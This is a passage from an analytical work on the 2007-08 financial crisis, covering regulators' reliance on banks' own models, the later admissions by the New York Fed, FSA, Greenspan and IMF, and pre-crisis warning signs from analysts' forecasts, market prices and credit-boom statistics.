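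But examiners also gave up an easy way of catching bad lending, which was to read a random sample of loan files. If 5% of a bank's mortgages have no proof of the borrower's income, an examiner who reads 60 files chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Asking whether the bank has a policy on proof of income may not reveal these loans.

Reading files would have helped examiners much less with the top slices of CDOs, because the underlying loans had been made to thousands of unfamiliar borrowers and were often two or three layers of securities away. Examiners needed an independent estimate of what the slices were worth, and neither the old method nor the new one provided it.

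Beim and McCurdy found that supervisors had come to depend on the banks' own data and models. Examiners were therefore likely to repeat the banks' mistakes. If a bank's model treated mortgage pools as unlikely to go bad together, an examiner who checked only that staff ran the model every day and reported its results to the right committee would have given the bank good marks.

The same had happened in Britain. Lord Turner's review of the FSA, published in March 2009, described how its staff had concentrated on a bank's organisation, systems and reporting lines, and had trusted senior managers to judge whether the business itself was too risky. In June 2007 the FSA allowed Northern Rock to calculate its capital needs with its own models. The bank concluded that it had capital to spare and announced a much larger dividend in July. In September it needed emergency support from the Bank of England.

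None of these steps ended supervisors' understanding suddenly. An examiner trained in the 1980s and still working in 2005 would have read fewer files and more risk reports each year, and could have thought each change sensible.

### What examiners missed and what they had noticed

In July 2008, between the rescue of Bear Stearns and the failure of Lehman Brothers, New York Fed staff wrote a confidential account of their own performance, *Observations on the Role of Supervision in the Current Financial Crisis* (2008). They conceded that they had failed to recognise how large the banks' risks would be in extreme conditions. Their account is better evidence than most later reviews because they did not yet know how the crisis would end.

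Supervisors found that they had missed the top CDO slices that banks had kept, and the long-term assets that banks had financed off their balance sheets and promised, openly or tacitly, to support. They had also missed how much banks and other firms relied on very short-term loans secured on securities, and how far cautious lenders had begun to accept collateral riskier than government bonds. Like investors, they had relied on credit ratings and paid too little attention to the size of highly rated holdings. In hindsight, they also thought that an accounting policy had left many banks with loss reserves close to their current losses, when reserves based on a normal downturn would have been larger.

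The staff traced many of these gaps to their stress tests, in which a bank estimates its losses under bad conditions. Supervisors had mostly asked whether a bank could survive trouble of its own, such as losing access to unsecured loans, and too rarely asked what would happen if every bank had the same trouble at once. Suppose investors can absorb $30 billion of mortgage securities in a week, and five banks each plan to raise $20 billion by selling such securities in an emergency. An examiner could reasonably approve each plan, but if all five banks sold in the same week, they would fall $70 billion short.

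Supervisors lacked some information altogether. Beim and McCurdy reported that supervisors noticed the SIVs very late, although banks they oversaw had set them up. The New York Fed had formal lead responsibility for 93 foreign banking organisations, according to its *Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009), but the 2008 note still listed adequate information on the big foreign firms' worldwide positions as something to obtain.

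In other cases supervisors had the information and did little with it. The staff wrote in 2008 that their reviews had raised concerns about tail risk, but that they "did not attempt to achieve a substantial change in that exposure". One initiative they were proud of was the New York Fed's financial risk committee, which brought together its market, research and supervision staff. Beim and McCurdy found that this committee had discussed subprime lending and recommended no action.

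The evidence of inaction is even stronger outside New York. In September 2008 the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, reported that the agency's staff had known before Bear Stearns collapsed that the firm was heavily concentrated in mortgage securities, borrowed a great deal and had weaknesses in how it managed mortgage risk. They had not made it reduce any of these risks. The firm met the SEC's capital requirements throughout, which suggests that the requirements were also wrong. The managers of the supervision programme disputed much of his report.

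The FSA's internal auditors reached a similar conclusion about Northern Rock in March 2008. The bank relied on markets to fund its mortgages, and its supervisors had not rigorously followed up this risk with its managers. They had allowed three years between full risk assessments and had not set the bank a programme of improvements. The auditors compared this with the supervision of other large firms and found Northern Rock to be an extreme case.

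Beim and McCurdy reported that supervisors had seen issues and not responded, and that almost nobody had imagined a collapse of the system. Both can be true, because an examiner may know that one bank values its mortgage securities carelessly, and a colleague may know that another depends on overnight loans, without either expecting both problems to matter in the same week. A January 2010 talk by Til Schuermann, a New York Fed economist on Beim's team, conveys how surprised insiders were. The slides, *Financial Market Stability and Systemic Risk* (Schuermann 2010), list "Words I thought I'd never hear", among them that an insurance company was systemically important.

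Both statements also suited the people making them, who could take credit for seeing the issue and be excused for not pressing it because nobody had imagined the result. But documents from before the interviews support both. The 2008 note shows that examiners had raised concerns, and the committee transcripts show that hardly anyone expected a general collapse.

The failure of imagination helps to explain the weak response. Forcing a profitable bank to sell assets would have meant a quarrel with its managers, and perhaps with other agencies, and few officials would start one over what looked like a moderate weakness. Many of the supervisors who "saw issues" had therefore recognised a problem but thought it harmless, which is a partial loss of understanding. The failure of imagination does not excuse the supervisors of Northern Rock or Bear Stearns, because they did not need to imagine a worldwide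 crisis to worry about a single firm that depended on short-term lenders.

### What supervisors could have learned by comparing banks

In March 2008, the Senior Supervisors Group, a committee of bank and securities supervisors from several countries, published a review of risk management at the large firms. It found marked differences between the firms. At some that avoided the worst losses, managers had begun sharing worries about mortgages across departments as early as mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to reduce their holdings. Some of these firms had also estimated for themselves what complicated securities were worth, rather than relying only on ratings.

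Supervisors could see several banks' estimates, while each bank knew only its own. If one bank valued a type of CDO slice at 85 cents on the dollar and another valued something similar at 100, an examiner could tell without a model that at least one of them was probably wrong. In their July 2008 note, New York Fed staff called such comparisons a supervisor's comparative advantage and proposed to do more of them. They had compared banks' valuation practices for complex products before the crisis, but had not identified the most damaging positions. Comparisons would probably have helped only if supervisors had been ready to act on the differences.

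The group's second report, in October 2009, was harsher. Supervisors had asked firms to grade themselves against earlier recommendations and concluded that the grades were generally too generous, which is further evidence against relying on banks to assess themselves. Many firms still could not quickly add up their exposures, and their boards had often failed to set a limit on risk and keep to it. But both reports were mainly about the banks' mistakes, and they came out before most supervisors had said much in public about their own.

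### Why concerns went no further

Beim expected technical problems and was surprised to find that the largest obstacle was the New York Fed's own culture. According to PropertyCasualty360, examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, whose push for consensus too often diluted findings. One interviewee described learning to drop a subject after superiors had rejected it a couple of times. Others wanted to know what their boss thought before giving an opinion.

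Beim and McCurdy also found that supervisors deferred to the banks. Many worked on a bank's premises and depended on its staff for information, and some thought avoiding confrontation would help them get it. "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in," one interviewee told the team, meaning that colleagues had adopted the bank's point of view. A belief that markets correct themselves made it even harder to tell a bank its judgement was wrong.

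The deference extended to other agencies. New York Fed staff admitted in 2008 that they had relied too much on the agencies that supervised each group's bank and securities business. They were more defensive about the results. They pointed out that losses were so far much larger, relative to capital, at institutions that the Federal Reserve did not supervise as a whole:

| Firm | Write-downs from mid-2007 to March 2008, as a share of capital |
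|---|---|
| UBS | 129% |
| Merrill Lynch | 112% |
| Citigroup | 33% |
| Wachovia | 9% |
| Bank of America | 7% |
| JPMorgan Chase | 5% |

This comparison looked reassuring in July. By early October Wachovia had agreed to an emergency sale, and in November the government had to rescue Citigroup with $20 billion of new capital and a guarantee on about $306 billion of its assets. Write-downs record losses that a bank has already accepted, so they were a poor guide to which bank would fail next. By using write-downs to judge their own success, staff relied on the kind of evidence that had misled them about the banks.

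The New York Fed separately inspected its own Bank Supervision Group and reported the results in its *Operations Review Report* (2009). The reviewers judged the supervision of Citigroup less than effective, although they thought the team assigned to it was well staffed and knowledgeable. If they were right, hiring more examiners would not have been enough to make that supervision effective.

The 2008 note draws one questionable lesson. It says that after the Enron scandal and the attacks of 11 September 2001, examiners spent too much time on consumer compliance and money laundering and too little on financial strength, and it proposes shifting the balance. This makes sense for Citigroup's CDOs, but consumer examiners were the right people to review the subprime lenders that the Federal Reserve had declined to examine.

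Beim recommended that the New York Fed hire expert examiners who were not afraid to speak up, and then encourage them to do so. In 2011 it hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, and sent her to Goldman Sachs, but fired her after seven months. Segarra, who had secretly recorded meetings, said that superiors had pressed her to change a critical finding about the firm's handling of conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that it had fired her for the finding, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit. In the recordings, supervisors discuss how firmly to challenge the bank, with the same hesitation that Beim had described, though a single disputed case can't establish whether the culture had changed.

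The IMF had similar problems, although it had no staff stationed inside banks. It reviews its member countries' economies, a process it calls surveillance. In 2011 its Independent Evaluation Office concluded that the IMF's surveillance from 2004 to 2007 had given few clear warnings and had generally been optimistic. The IMF had praised American and British finance and had recommended that some other rich countries make similar reforms. The evaluators blamed groupthink, departments that did not share what they knew, and a widespread assumption that a major crisis in a large rich economy was unlikely. Some staff had been reluctant to challenge the most powerful member governments.

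The evaluators found that Rajan's 2005 warning had little influence on the IMF's main publications, although he worked there. They expected the IMF to have drawn attention to the risks, not to have predicted the date of the crisis. IMF economists did not depend on a bank for their information, so deference to banks cannot explain everything that went wrong in New York. The assumption that large rich economies were safe probably mattered in both places.

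### Greenspan's testimony and the other admissions

In his prepared statement to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform on 23 October 2008, Alan Greenspan said that people who had relied on lenders' self-interest to protect shareholders, "myself especially", were in shocked disbelief. He also recalled his 2005 warning about the low price of risk. He blamed the risk models, which used data from only the past two decades, "a period of euphoria". He thought banks would have held much more capital if they had also fitted the models to harder times.

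The committee's chairman, Henry Waxman, asked Greenspan whether his ideology had pushed him into decisions he regretted. Greenspan answered that he had found a flaw in the model he thought defined how the world works, but did not know how significant or permanent it was. He said he was shocked because he had seen considerable evidence for forty years or more that the model worked exceptionally well.

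Greenspan said that he had relied on banks to control dangers that he knew about in general terms. He did not say that the Federal Reserve lacked data or that its examiners could not interpret it. By his own account, the intellectual structure behind the risk models had collapsed in the summer of 2007, so a belief he had held for forty years gave way within about fifteen months of market trouble. Born, Buffett and Rajan had shown that the belief was open to challenge long before then.

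AIG had sold $79 billion of swaps on mortgage securities, according to CNNMoney's *Financial crisis was avoidable* (2011). Scott Polakoff, acting director of the Office of Thrift Supervision, told Congress in March 2009 that his agency had looked too narrowly at the credit quality of the debts AIG guaranteed and had not paid enough attention to the cash AIG would have to hand over if ratings fell. In January 2010 Ben Bernanke said that supervisors' efforts to improve mortgage lending had come too late or been insufficient.

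The table sets the main admissions in order. Some concern more than one failure, and the labels in the last column are a judgement.

| Date | Who | What they admitted | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | A group of senior US financial officials | Supervisors had not insisted on disclosure of off-balance-sheet vehicles | Missing data |
| March 2008 | Hector Sants, chief executive of the FSA | Supervision of Northern Rock was not of an acceptable standard | Danger seen, too little done |
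| July 2008, in confidence | New York Fed staff | They missed the top CDO slices, and did not act on concerns about tail risk | Data misread; danger seen, too little done |
| September 2008 | Christopher Cox, chairman of the SEC | Voluntary supervision of investment banks did not work | Lack of power to act |
| October 2008 | Alan Greenspan | He had relied on lenders' self-interest | Danger thought harmless |
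| March 2009 | Lord Turner, chairman of the FSA | Supervisors had trusted markets and managers, and studied single firms more than the system | Danger thought harmless; data misread |
| March 2009 | Scott Polakoff | Supervisors judged AIG's swaps by credit quality and neglected its need for cash | Data misread |
| 2009, in confidence | Beim and McCurdy, for the New York Fed | Supervisors noticed SIVs late, relied on banks' models and did not respond to issues | Missing data; data misread; danger seen, too little done |
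| January 2010 | Ben Bernanke | Action on mortgage lending came too late or was insufficient | Danger seen, too little done |
| February 2011 | The IMF's evaluation office | Staff gave few clear warnings and assumed a major crisis was unlikely | Danger thought harmless |

All of these admissions came after August 2007, and most came within months of a particular firm's failure or rescue. But supervisors did not all recognize their failures at the same time. Northern Rock prompted the FSA's admission and Bear Stearns prompted the SEC's, while the New York Fed's staff had written most of their list before Lehman failed.

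### Whether the crisis was avoidable

In January 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that "this financial crisis was avoidable". Six of its ten members, all appointed by Democrats, supported the report. They argued that officials had ignored or discounted many warning signs, including the growth of risky lending and reports of mortgage fraud.

The majority also rejected the defence that supervisors had lacked the necessary powers, and saw supervisors' refusal to act as the main failure. They thought the SEC could have demanded more capital from the investment banks, though its programme was voluntary, and that the New York Fed could have restrained Citigroup. They also thought policymakers could have stopped what they called the runaway mortgage securitisation train.

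The four Republican appointees dissented in two statements. Peter Wallison blamed government housing policy, which he thought had pushed Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and other lenders into making or buying weak loans. The R Street Institute (2018), a think tank, observed that the commission had in effect delivered three reports.

The other dissent, *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, bears more directly on supervision. In it, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas argued that the majority had paid too little attention to the rest of the world. Britain, Spain, Australia, France and Ireland also had housing bubbles, and some of these countries made little use of American-style securitisation. Large financial firms failed in Britain, Germany, Iceland and Spain under different supervisors, some with stricter rules. The dissenters asked how Greenspan's deregulatory ideology could have caused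 supervisory failures across Europe.

They proposed ten essential causes, including a worldwide credit bubble, firms' concentrated bets on housing, and too little capital. They partly blamed ineffective supervision for the conduct of AIG and of Countrywide, a very large mortgage lender, and wanted more attention paid to weak international standards on capital and liquidity.

The three dissenters' comparison is a strong objection to any explanation that depends on one American official or agency, but a much weaker one to the idea that supervisors in many countries made the same mistake. Turner's review described a British agency that trusted markets and managers much as Greenspan did, and banks on both sides of the Atlantic calculated their capital under related international rules. German and Swiss banks lost money on the same American mortgage securities. A shared way of supervising is one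 of the common factors the dissenters asked for.

Spain's central bank made banks hold capital against vehicles like SIVs as if the assets were on their own balance sheets, so Spanish banks had little reason to set them up. This closed a gap that American supervisors noticed very late, but it didn't prevent a huge property boom or the later failure of many Spanish savings banks. Supervisors could evidently have avoided particular losses, but calling the crisis "avoidable" is a stronger claim, and nobody can test it.

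### Hindsight and self-interest

Hennessey gave a more personal reason for his dissent in KUNC's *The Crisis Reports* (2011). He said he had found it very difficult to explain precisely what people could and could not have foreseen, which he had wanted to do. He did not know whether the crisis was foreseeable. Bernanke had gone further, according to Worth's *Lessons from the Fall*, telling the commission that regulators could never have anticipated the "perfect storm" that occurred. That claim is hard to reconcile with his admission that efforts on mortgage lending came too late, since officials had anticipated at least that part.

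Hindsight distorts judgement even when nobody has a reputation to defend. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. They rated that ending as considerably more likely than did people who had read the same description without it. They also seemed unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them. Anyone who reads the files on Bear Stearns now knows the outcome too, and is open to the same bias.

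Investigators of a failed firm also tend to collect warning signs without checking how common they were at other firms. Suppose a supervisor oversees 20 firms and 2 of them fail. Both had worrying signs, but so did 10 of the 18 survivors. A supervisor who acted on the signs would have been right about 2 firms in 12, or 17%, which is only a little better than the 10% of all firms that failed. This objection applies to Kotz's report, because all five big investment banks were borrowing heavily. But within six months of Bear Stearns' rescue, none of the other four was in a comfortable position either, which weakens the objection. The FSA's auditors partly avoided the problem by looking at several firms.

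Institutions also have reasons to prefer some admissions to others. An agency that says it lacked information or legal authority is arguing for more of both. One that says everybody believed in efficient markets shares the blame with a whole profession. Admitting that staff knew of a danger and left it alone is much more damaging, since it implies that someone should have acted. An inspector general, internal auditors and an outside commission pressed this charge hardest in public. New York Fed staff also admitted it, but in a confidential note.

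Supervisors' accounts are therefore more credible when they go against their own interests. The 2008 note is persuasive where its writers describe concerns they failed to pursue, and less so where they blame the supervisors of Citigroup's bank or call their own earlier priorities right for the time. Greenspan's admission in October 2008 contradicted what he had defended, so it carries more weight than his testimony in April 2010, when he told the commission that he had been right about 70% of the time in his career and wrong 30%.

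The same motives also affect when officials publicly admitted a problem, which may be long after they recognised it. In June 2008 New York Fed officials were still dealing with investors who could panic at a hint of doubt about the banks. A month later the New York Fed's staff were privately listing what they had missed and proposing exercises to rehearse the failure of a major firm, but Lehman failed before they could have done much rehearsing.

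## What insiders, market prices and statistics showed before the crisis

The supervisors who reviewed their own failure admitted that they had relied on the banks' data and models and on calm markets. If others had seen more, examiners could easily have remedied this by questioning the banks' specialists, checking market prices or running statistical tests.

### What the banks' analysts forecast in 2005

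Foreclosures on subprime loans could exceed forecasts because house prices fell further than expected, or because borrowers reacted to the fall more than expected. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, separated the two with a simple equation:

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

Here *f* is foreclosures, *p* is house prices and *t* is time. The first term on the right measures how strongly foreclosures respond to prices, and the second measures how fast prices change. To find out which term investors had misjudged, the economists read reports that analysts at five large banks and the rating agencies wrote between 2004 and 2006.

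In August 2005, a bank published a full set of scenarios for a pool of 2005 subprime loans. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) identified the bank as Lehman Brothers and gave the loss it forecast in each scenario. The last column multiplies each loss by the scenario's probability.

| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Loss on the pool | Share of expected loss |
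|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% | 0.21 |
| Modestly aggressive | Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% | 0.48 |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% | 2.80 |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% | 1.67 |
| Meltdown | Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% | 0.86 |
| Expected loss | | 100% | | 6.0% |

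House prices then did slightly worse than in the meltdown scenario. By 2008 market prices implied losses of 17% to 22% on pools like this one, about three times Lehman's expected loss. The analysts had forecast the effects of a fall in prices very well, but had given the fall a one-in-twenty chance. They did not discuss the meltdown in their text, although their tables showed that it would cause widespread defaults.

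The expected loss, an average across the scenarios, does not show most of the danger. Suppose Lehman had made the meltdown five times as likely, at 25%, and cut the base case to 30%. The expected loss would have risen only from 6.0% to 8.3%. The risk to holders of the safest slices would have risen much more, because the meltdown was the only scenario that threatened any triple-A slice.

Lehman gave a 5% chance to an outcome that threatened some triple-A mortgage securities, even though these were supposed to be nearly riskless. Of the 6,137 mortgage securities that Standard & Poor's had rated triple-A between 1978 and 2004, only 0.07% had defaulted. Lehman also gave a combined chance of 20% to the two worst scenarios, either of which would wipe out the lowest-rated slices, the kind that went into many CDOs. Foote and colleagues report that the vast majority of the original triple-A mortgage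 slices eventually paid off, but the triple-A slices of CDOs did not. Gerardi and colleagues found no report from 2005 or 2006 that put the whole story together.

Standard & Poor's differed from others on how much damage falling house prices would do. In September 2005 it considered a pool of mortgages in which half the houses lost 30% of their value and the other half lost 10%. It predicted a lifetime loss of 5.8%, which would leave every investment-grade slice unharmed. Analysts at one of the banks ran the same scenario that December and expected a loss more than twice as large. A supervisor with both documents would have known, without forecasting house prices, that the ratings relied on the lower estimate.

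### Whether the low odds were reasonable

Analysts had one reasonable argument for thinking a meltdown unlikely. National house prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972, as one bank pointed out in December 2005. A month earlier, another bank's analysts had objected that such claims were true only before adjusting for inflation.

Thirty-three years without a national fall in house prices could not rule out odds several times higher than Lehman's. If the chance of a fall had been 9% every year, or nearly 25% over three years, a run of 33 years without one would still have happened about one time in twenty. House prices also tend to keep moving in one direction for years, so the 33 years amount to fewer than 33 independent tests.

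Analysts also had more data than they thought. Their databases held few examples of falling house prices, but prices had risen at very different speeds in different cities. In April 2006 JPMorgan's analysts noted that 20% of borrowers were behind on their payments in Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen 6% since they took out their loans, compared with 2% in Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen 88%.

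Gerardi and colleagues also tested what a careful researcher could have predicted. They estimated a model on Massachusetts records from 2000 to 2004, when house prices almost never fell, and then ran it with the prices that actually followed. It accounted for about 85% of the foreclosures by the end of 2007 among people who had bought with subprime loans in 2004, and 63% among those who had bought in 2005. The Massachusetts records tracked households, whereas the industry's tracked loans, so a family that refinanced twice and then defaulted appeared in the industry's data as two successes and one failure.

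The test was limited because it relied on future prices, which nobody had in 2005. A model fitted to a longer run of Massachusetts data did much worse. The researchers conceded that an analyst who picked the most favourable model could have stayed optimistic.

They also found that lending standards had slipped, as earlier warnings said. But the average loan from 2006 defaulted more often than the riskiest category of loans from 2004, so the loans' features alone cannot explain the losses. Foote and colleagues found that 84% of borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010 were still making their original payment when they first fell behind. The payment jumps that supervisors worried about in their 2006 guidance preceded only 12% of foreclosures. Gerardi and colleagues took no position on whether easy lending had pushed up house prices. If it had, weak standards also contributed to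 the fall in prices.

Analysts gave up their optimism late and quickly. JPMorgan's updates on house prices were titled "Continuing declines with stronger stabilization signs" in January 2007 and "Near the bottom on HPA" (house price appreciation) on 20 September. Six weeks later the title began with "UGLY!". By May 2008 the same team expected prices to fall another 15% within a year. House prices had fallen gradually throughout this period, and new figures came out every month.

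### Whether insiders believed their own forecasts

These analysts worked for banks that sold mortgage securities, and those banks had reason to call a disaster unlikely. The analysts' reports can't show what they privately thought.

Foote and colleagues used the pattern of losses to argue that insiders had not knowingly fooled outsiders, because in that case insiders should have gained and outsiders lost. By June 2008 Citigroup had lost $42.9 billion on mortgages, UBS $38.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $37.1 billion, and six of the ten biggest losers owned companies that made subprime loans. Bear Stearns executives had put their own money into the two hedge funds that collapsed in 2007. The biggest winner was John Paulson, a hedge fund manager with no background in mortgages, who made $15 billion by buying insurance against subprime defaults.

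This is good evidence against a conspiracy by whole firms but weaker evidence about individuals, because under Rajan's theory of pay, a manager can get rich from a risk that later ruins the employer. Paulson's example should also be treated with caution, because in a large market somebody is always betting on each outcome, and people remember the winner.

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used the personal home purchases and sales of people in mortgage securitisation to study their beliefs apart from their job incentives. They drew 400 mid-level managers, such as traders and vice presidents, from the attendance list of the industry's main conference in early 2006, and used public records to find every home these people bought or sold between 2000 and 2010. A house is a large part of most families' wealth, even on Wall Street, and bonuses gave the managers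 no reason to overpay for their own.

The comparison groups were 400 analysts who followed large listed companies other than homebuilders, and 400 lawyers outside property law who matched the managers in age and location. Managers who knew a crash was coming should have sold homes in 2004–06, or at least avoided buying second or more expensive ones.

The managers neither held back from buying homes nor sold early. In 2005 they made about 12 purchases of a second or more expensive home per 100 homeowners, against 7 for the equity analysts and 8 for the lawyers. They sold a home without replacing it about 2 times per 100 homeowners, against 4 and 6. Over the whole period, their trading left them worse off than if they had kept the homes they owned in 2000, and their return was 2.7 percentage points lower than the equity analysts'. People who sold mortgage securities, the group one would most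 expect to have been privately cautious, did worse than those who bought them. Staff at the firms that fared worst in the crisis also did worse than staff at the firms that fared best.

Another possible explanation is that the managers had more money. Their average income at the time of purchase rose 37% between 2000–03 and 2004–06, against 16% for the equity analysts. But if the managers had expected the bonuses to stop, they should have spent less relative to their income than other people did. They did not, and many sold the homes in 2007–09. The income data are noisy, and the gap in purchases is clearer against the equity analysts than against the lawyers.

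Cheng and colleagues could not tell whether a manager had hedged in some other way, although betting against house prices was difficult. They also measured beliefs about the managers' own housing markets, not about subprime loans. The staff whose emails mocked the securities they were selling may well have thought particular deals were rubbish and still expected their own homes to gain value. The study rules out general awareness of a coming crash, but a few people may have foreseen it.

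An earlier draft by Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) also included property lawyers, who did better with their own homes than the securitisation managers did. That finding was preliminary, but it suggests that experience with property was more useful than experience with the securities.

With better access to the banks' specialists, supervisors would mostly have heard the same optimism, which the specialists sincerely held. Supervisors would also have obtained a loss forecast for each price path, which the specialists were able to supply but seldom had to.

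### When market prices turned

Investors had no easy way to bet against subprime loans until June 2005, when dealers agreed on a standard contract for credit default swaps on mortgage securities. The ABX indices, which track the cost of insuring groups of subprime securities, began trading in January 2006. Before then, supervisors had no public price to watch.

The ABX dates below come from Gerardi and colleagues and concern securities issued in late 2005. The last column is based on the Turner review, which found that the cost of insuring big banks' debt fell for years to a record low in the first half of 2007.

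| Period | House prices | Insuring triple-B subprime securities | Insuring triple-A subprime securities | Insuring big banks' debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Growth slowed, and prices were falling by autumn | No change | No change | Very low |
| First quarter of 2007 | Investors now had the figures for autumn | Cost began to rise | Little change | Near its lowest |
| August 2007 | Still falling | Cost jumped again | First signs of trouble | Rising |

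The triple-B price began to fall only after published figures showed that house prices were falling, but this was still about six months before the panic of August 2007. Supervisors could have used those months to ask which banks held CDOs made from triple-B slices, which they could not learn from the price.

The price of insuring bank debt misled anyone who took it as a measure of safety. The yearly fee, as a percentage of the debt insured, is roughly the yearly chance of default times the share of the debt's value that a default would destroy. If the fee is 0.2% and a default would destroy 60% of the value, the implied chance of default is about 0.33% a year, or one in 300. Fees that low suggest strong confidence in the bank.

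Creditors lose nothing if the government rescues a firm. Bear Stearns, Citigroup and AIG all needed rescuing in 2008, and their bondholders were paid. Lehman's creditors were the exception and took large losses. The low fees for insuring the banks' debt may therefore have been a fairly accurate forecast that creditors would be paid, but not a forecast of whether the banks were sound. Investors also relied on the banks' own accounts, so the low fees added little to what examiners already believed.

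### Whether statistics can predict a crisis

Statistical work has done better, at least in hindsight. In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) looked for periods when credit and asset prices had both risen fast over the previous three years, which they called the red zone, or R-zone. A country enters the R-zone when its three-year credit growth is in the top fifth of the sample and growth in the matching asset price (shares for business credit, houses for household credit) is in the top third. Their data covered 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Financial Crises Are Predictable* (2022).

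A country in the R-zone had a 40% chance of a financial crisis within the next three years, compared with about 7% in normal times.

*Predictable Financial Crises*, by Greenwood and colleagues, leaves out credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, because few countries have long records of them. The paper says that spreads would probably have improved its forecasts. Other research has found that unusually low spreads tend to come a couple of years before bad times. On this evidence, the low price of risk that reassured the New York Fed's staff in June 2005 should have worried them.

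Supervisors did not yet have the R-zone in 2005, but they had a similar measure, which economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) had been developing since 2002. Borio and White drew on the same idea in their 2003 warning. The measure, now called the credit gap, is the ratio of private credit to national output minus that ratio's long-run trend. If credit is 170% of a year's output and the trend is 160%, the gap is 10 points. Under international rules agreed in 2010, supervisors start to consider extra capital for banks when the gap passes 2 points, and the suggested amount reaches its maximum at 10 points.

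In the BIS's data, the US credit-to-GDP gap was above 2 points for several years before 2007. That counts in its favour, because its designers had published the idea before the crisis. The measure's main weakness as an alarm is that it can stay high for years, so supervisors can't use it to tell which year to act.

The Federal Reserve economists Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl raised a different objection in 2011. They compared the American gap as calculated at the time with the gap calculated from later data. The two often differed by as much as the gap itself, mainly because new data change the estimated trend. The BIS's economists could reply that a warning is useful if it works with the data available at the time, even if the trend is later revised. That is a fair answer about prediction, but an official in 2005 would still have had to defend a number that might soon change.

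Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, reached a far more pessimistic conclusion. They tested whether more than sixty possible causes, all measured in 2006 or earlier, could explain differences in how badly 107 countries suffered in 2008. They measured the damage by combining changes in output, share prices, the exchange rate and the country's credit rating. They could not link most of the commonly cited causes, including rises in house and share prices, to the damage. Since a warning system must also predict the timing of a crisis, they doubted that such systems could work. In an update, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis* (2011), they again found few reliable indicators, although richer countries seemed to suffer more and countries with current account surpluses less.

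The two results conflict less than they appear to. Greenwood and colleagues asked whether a country that has had a credit boom is more likely to have its own crisis. Rose and Spiegel asked which countries a single worldwide crisis hurt most, and deliberately set aside the ways trouble spreads from one country to another. That spread caused much of the harm in 2008. German banks lost money on American mortgages although Germany had no housing boom, and exporters suffered because their customers stopped buying. A measure of domestic credit will miss such countries, as Borio and his colleague Mathias Drehmann recognised in 2009.

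The evidence suggests that credit booms raise the odds of a home-grown crisis several times over, but that domestic statistics give little indication of which other countries will be hurt. American supervisors faced a crisis that followed a credit boom at home, while German supervisors faced one that came from abroad and that their own country's statistics could do little to predict.

### Slow recovery from shocks

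Ecologists and physicists look for a different kind of warning. Some systems, when close to an abrupt change, recover more and more slowly from small disturbances. A simple model shows why this leaves a trace:

x(t+1) = a × x(t) + random shock

Here *x* is the distance from the system's usual state, and *a*, between 0 and 1, is the part of a disturbance that remains after one period. Half of a disturbance is gone after one period if *a* is 0.5, and after between six and seven periods if *a* is 0.9. As *a* rises, each value also becomes more like the last one, and the swings grow, because the variance of *x* is the variance of the shocks divided by (1 − *a*²). That is 1.3 times the shock variance when *a* is 0.5 and 5.3 times when *a* is 0.9.

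The method has worked in nature. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake in Michigan and found such signs more than a year before the lake's food web finished changing.

Statistical warning signs have had mixed results in finance. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues tested American share indices and found that swings grew before crashes, but that successive values did not become more alike. Cees Diks, Cars Hommes and Juanxi Wang found good evidence that recovery from small shocks slowed before the 1987 crash, but little consistent evidence of this before 2008. The signs may be harder to detect in markets than in lakes partly because traders profit from predictable patterns and so remove them from prices, and partly because banks are harder to measure.

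Tiziano Squartini, Iman van Lelyveld and Diego Garlaschelli examined what Dutch banks owed one another each quarter from 1998 to 2008. Measured against a crude benchmark, the pattern of debts changed abruptly in 2008, without warning. When they accounted for some banks having far more connections than others, the change was gradual and began in 2005. The early signs disappeared when they reconstructed the network from each bank's totals, as supervisors usually had to. They studied one country, after the crisis, so their work can't show that anyone would have read the signs correctly in 2005. The study is still a good example of how one event can look sudden or gradual depending on the data.

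### How often a supervisor would have acted for nothing

If a supervisor had acted every time a country entered the R-zone, then at the published rate 40 of every 100 warnings would have come before a crisis and 60 would not. The share of crises that follow a signal depends on how often the signal appears. The table assumes 1,000 yearly readings and a 7% risk of crisis when there is no signal. It can count the same crisis more than once, because a crisis may follow several yearly readings.

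| Readings with a signal | Followed by a crisis | Not followed by one | Crises with no signal | Share of crises signalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 67 | 23% |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 63 | 39% |
| 200 | 80 | 120 | 56 | 59% |

A supervisor who acted on the signal would be responding to a false alarm three times out of five. If signals are independent, the chance that the first two are both false is 36%. After two false alarms, few officials would find it easy to restrain lending a third time.

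Some of the 60 false alarms would still be useful, because the crisis might come in the fourth year or the supervisor might have prevented it. Even a signal that is usually wrong can be worth acting on. If a crisis costs 10% of a year's output and acting removes a quarter of the risk, acting is worth 1% of output when the chance of a crisis is 40%, but less than 0.2% in normal times, when the chance is 7%. VoxEU's *Predictable financial crises* accordingly recommends leaning against credit booms with measures such as variable capital requirements and limits on the size of mortgages.

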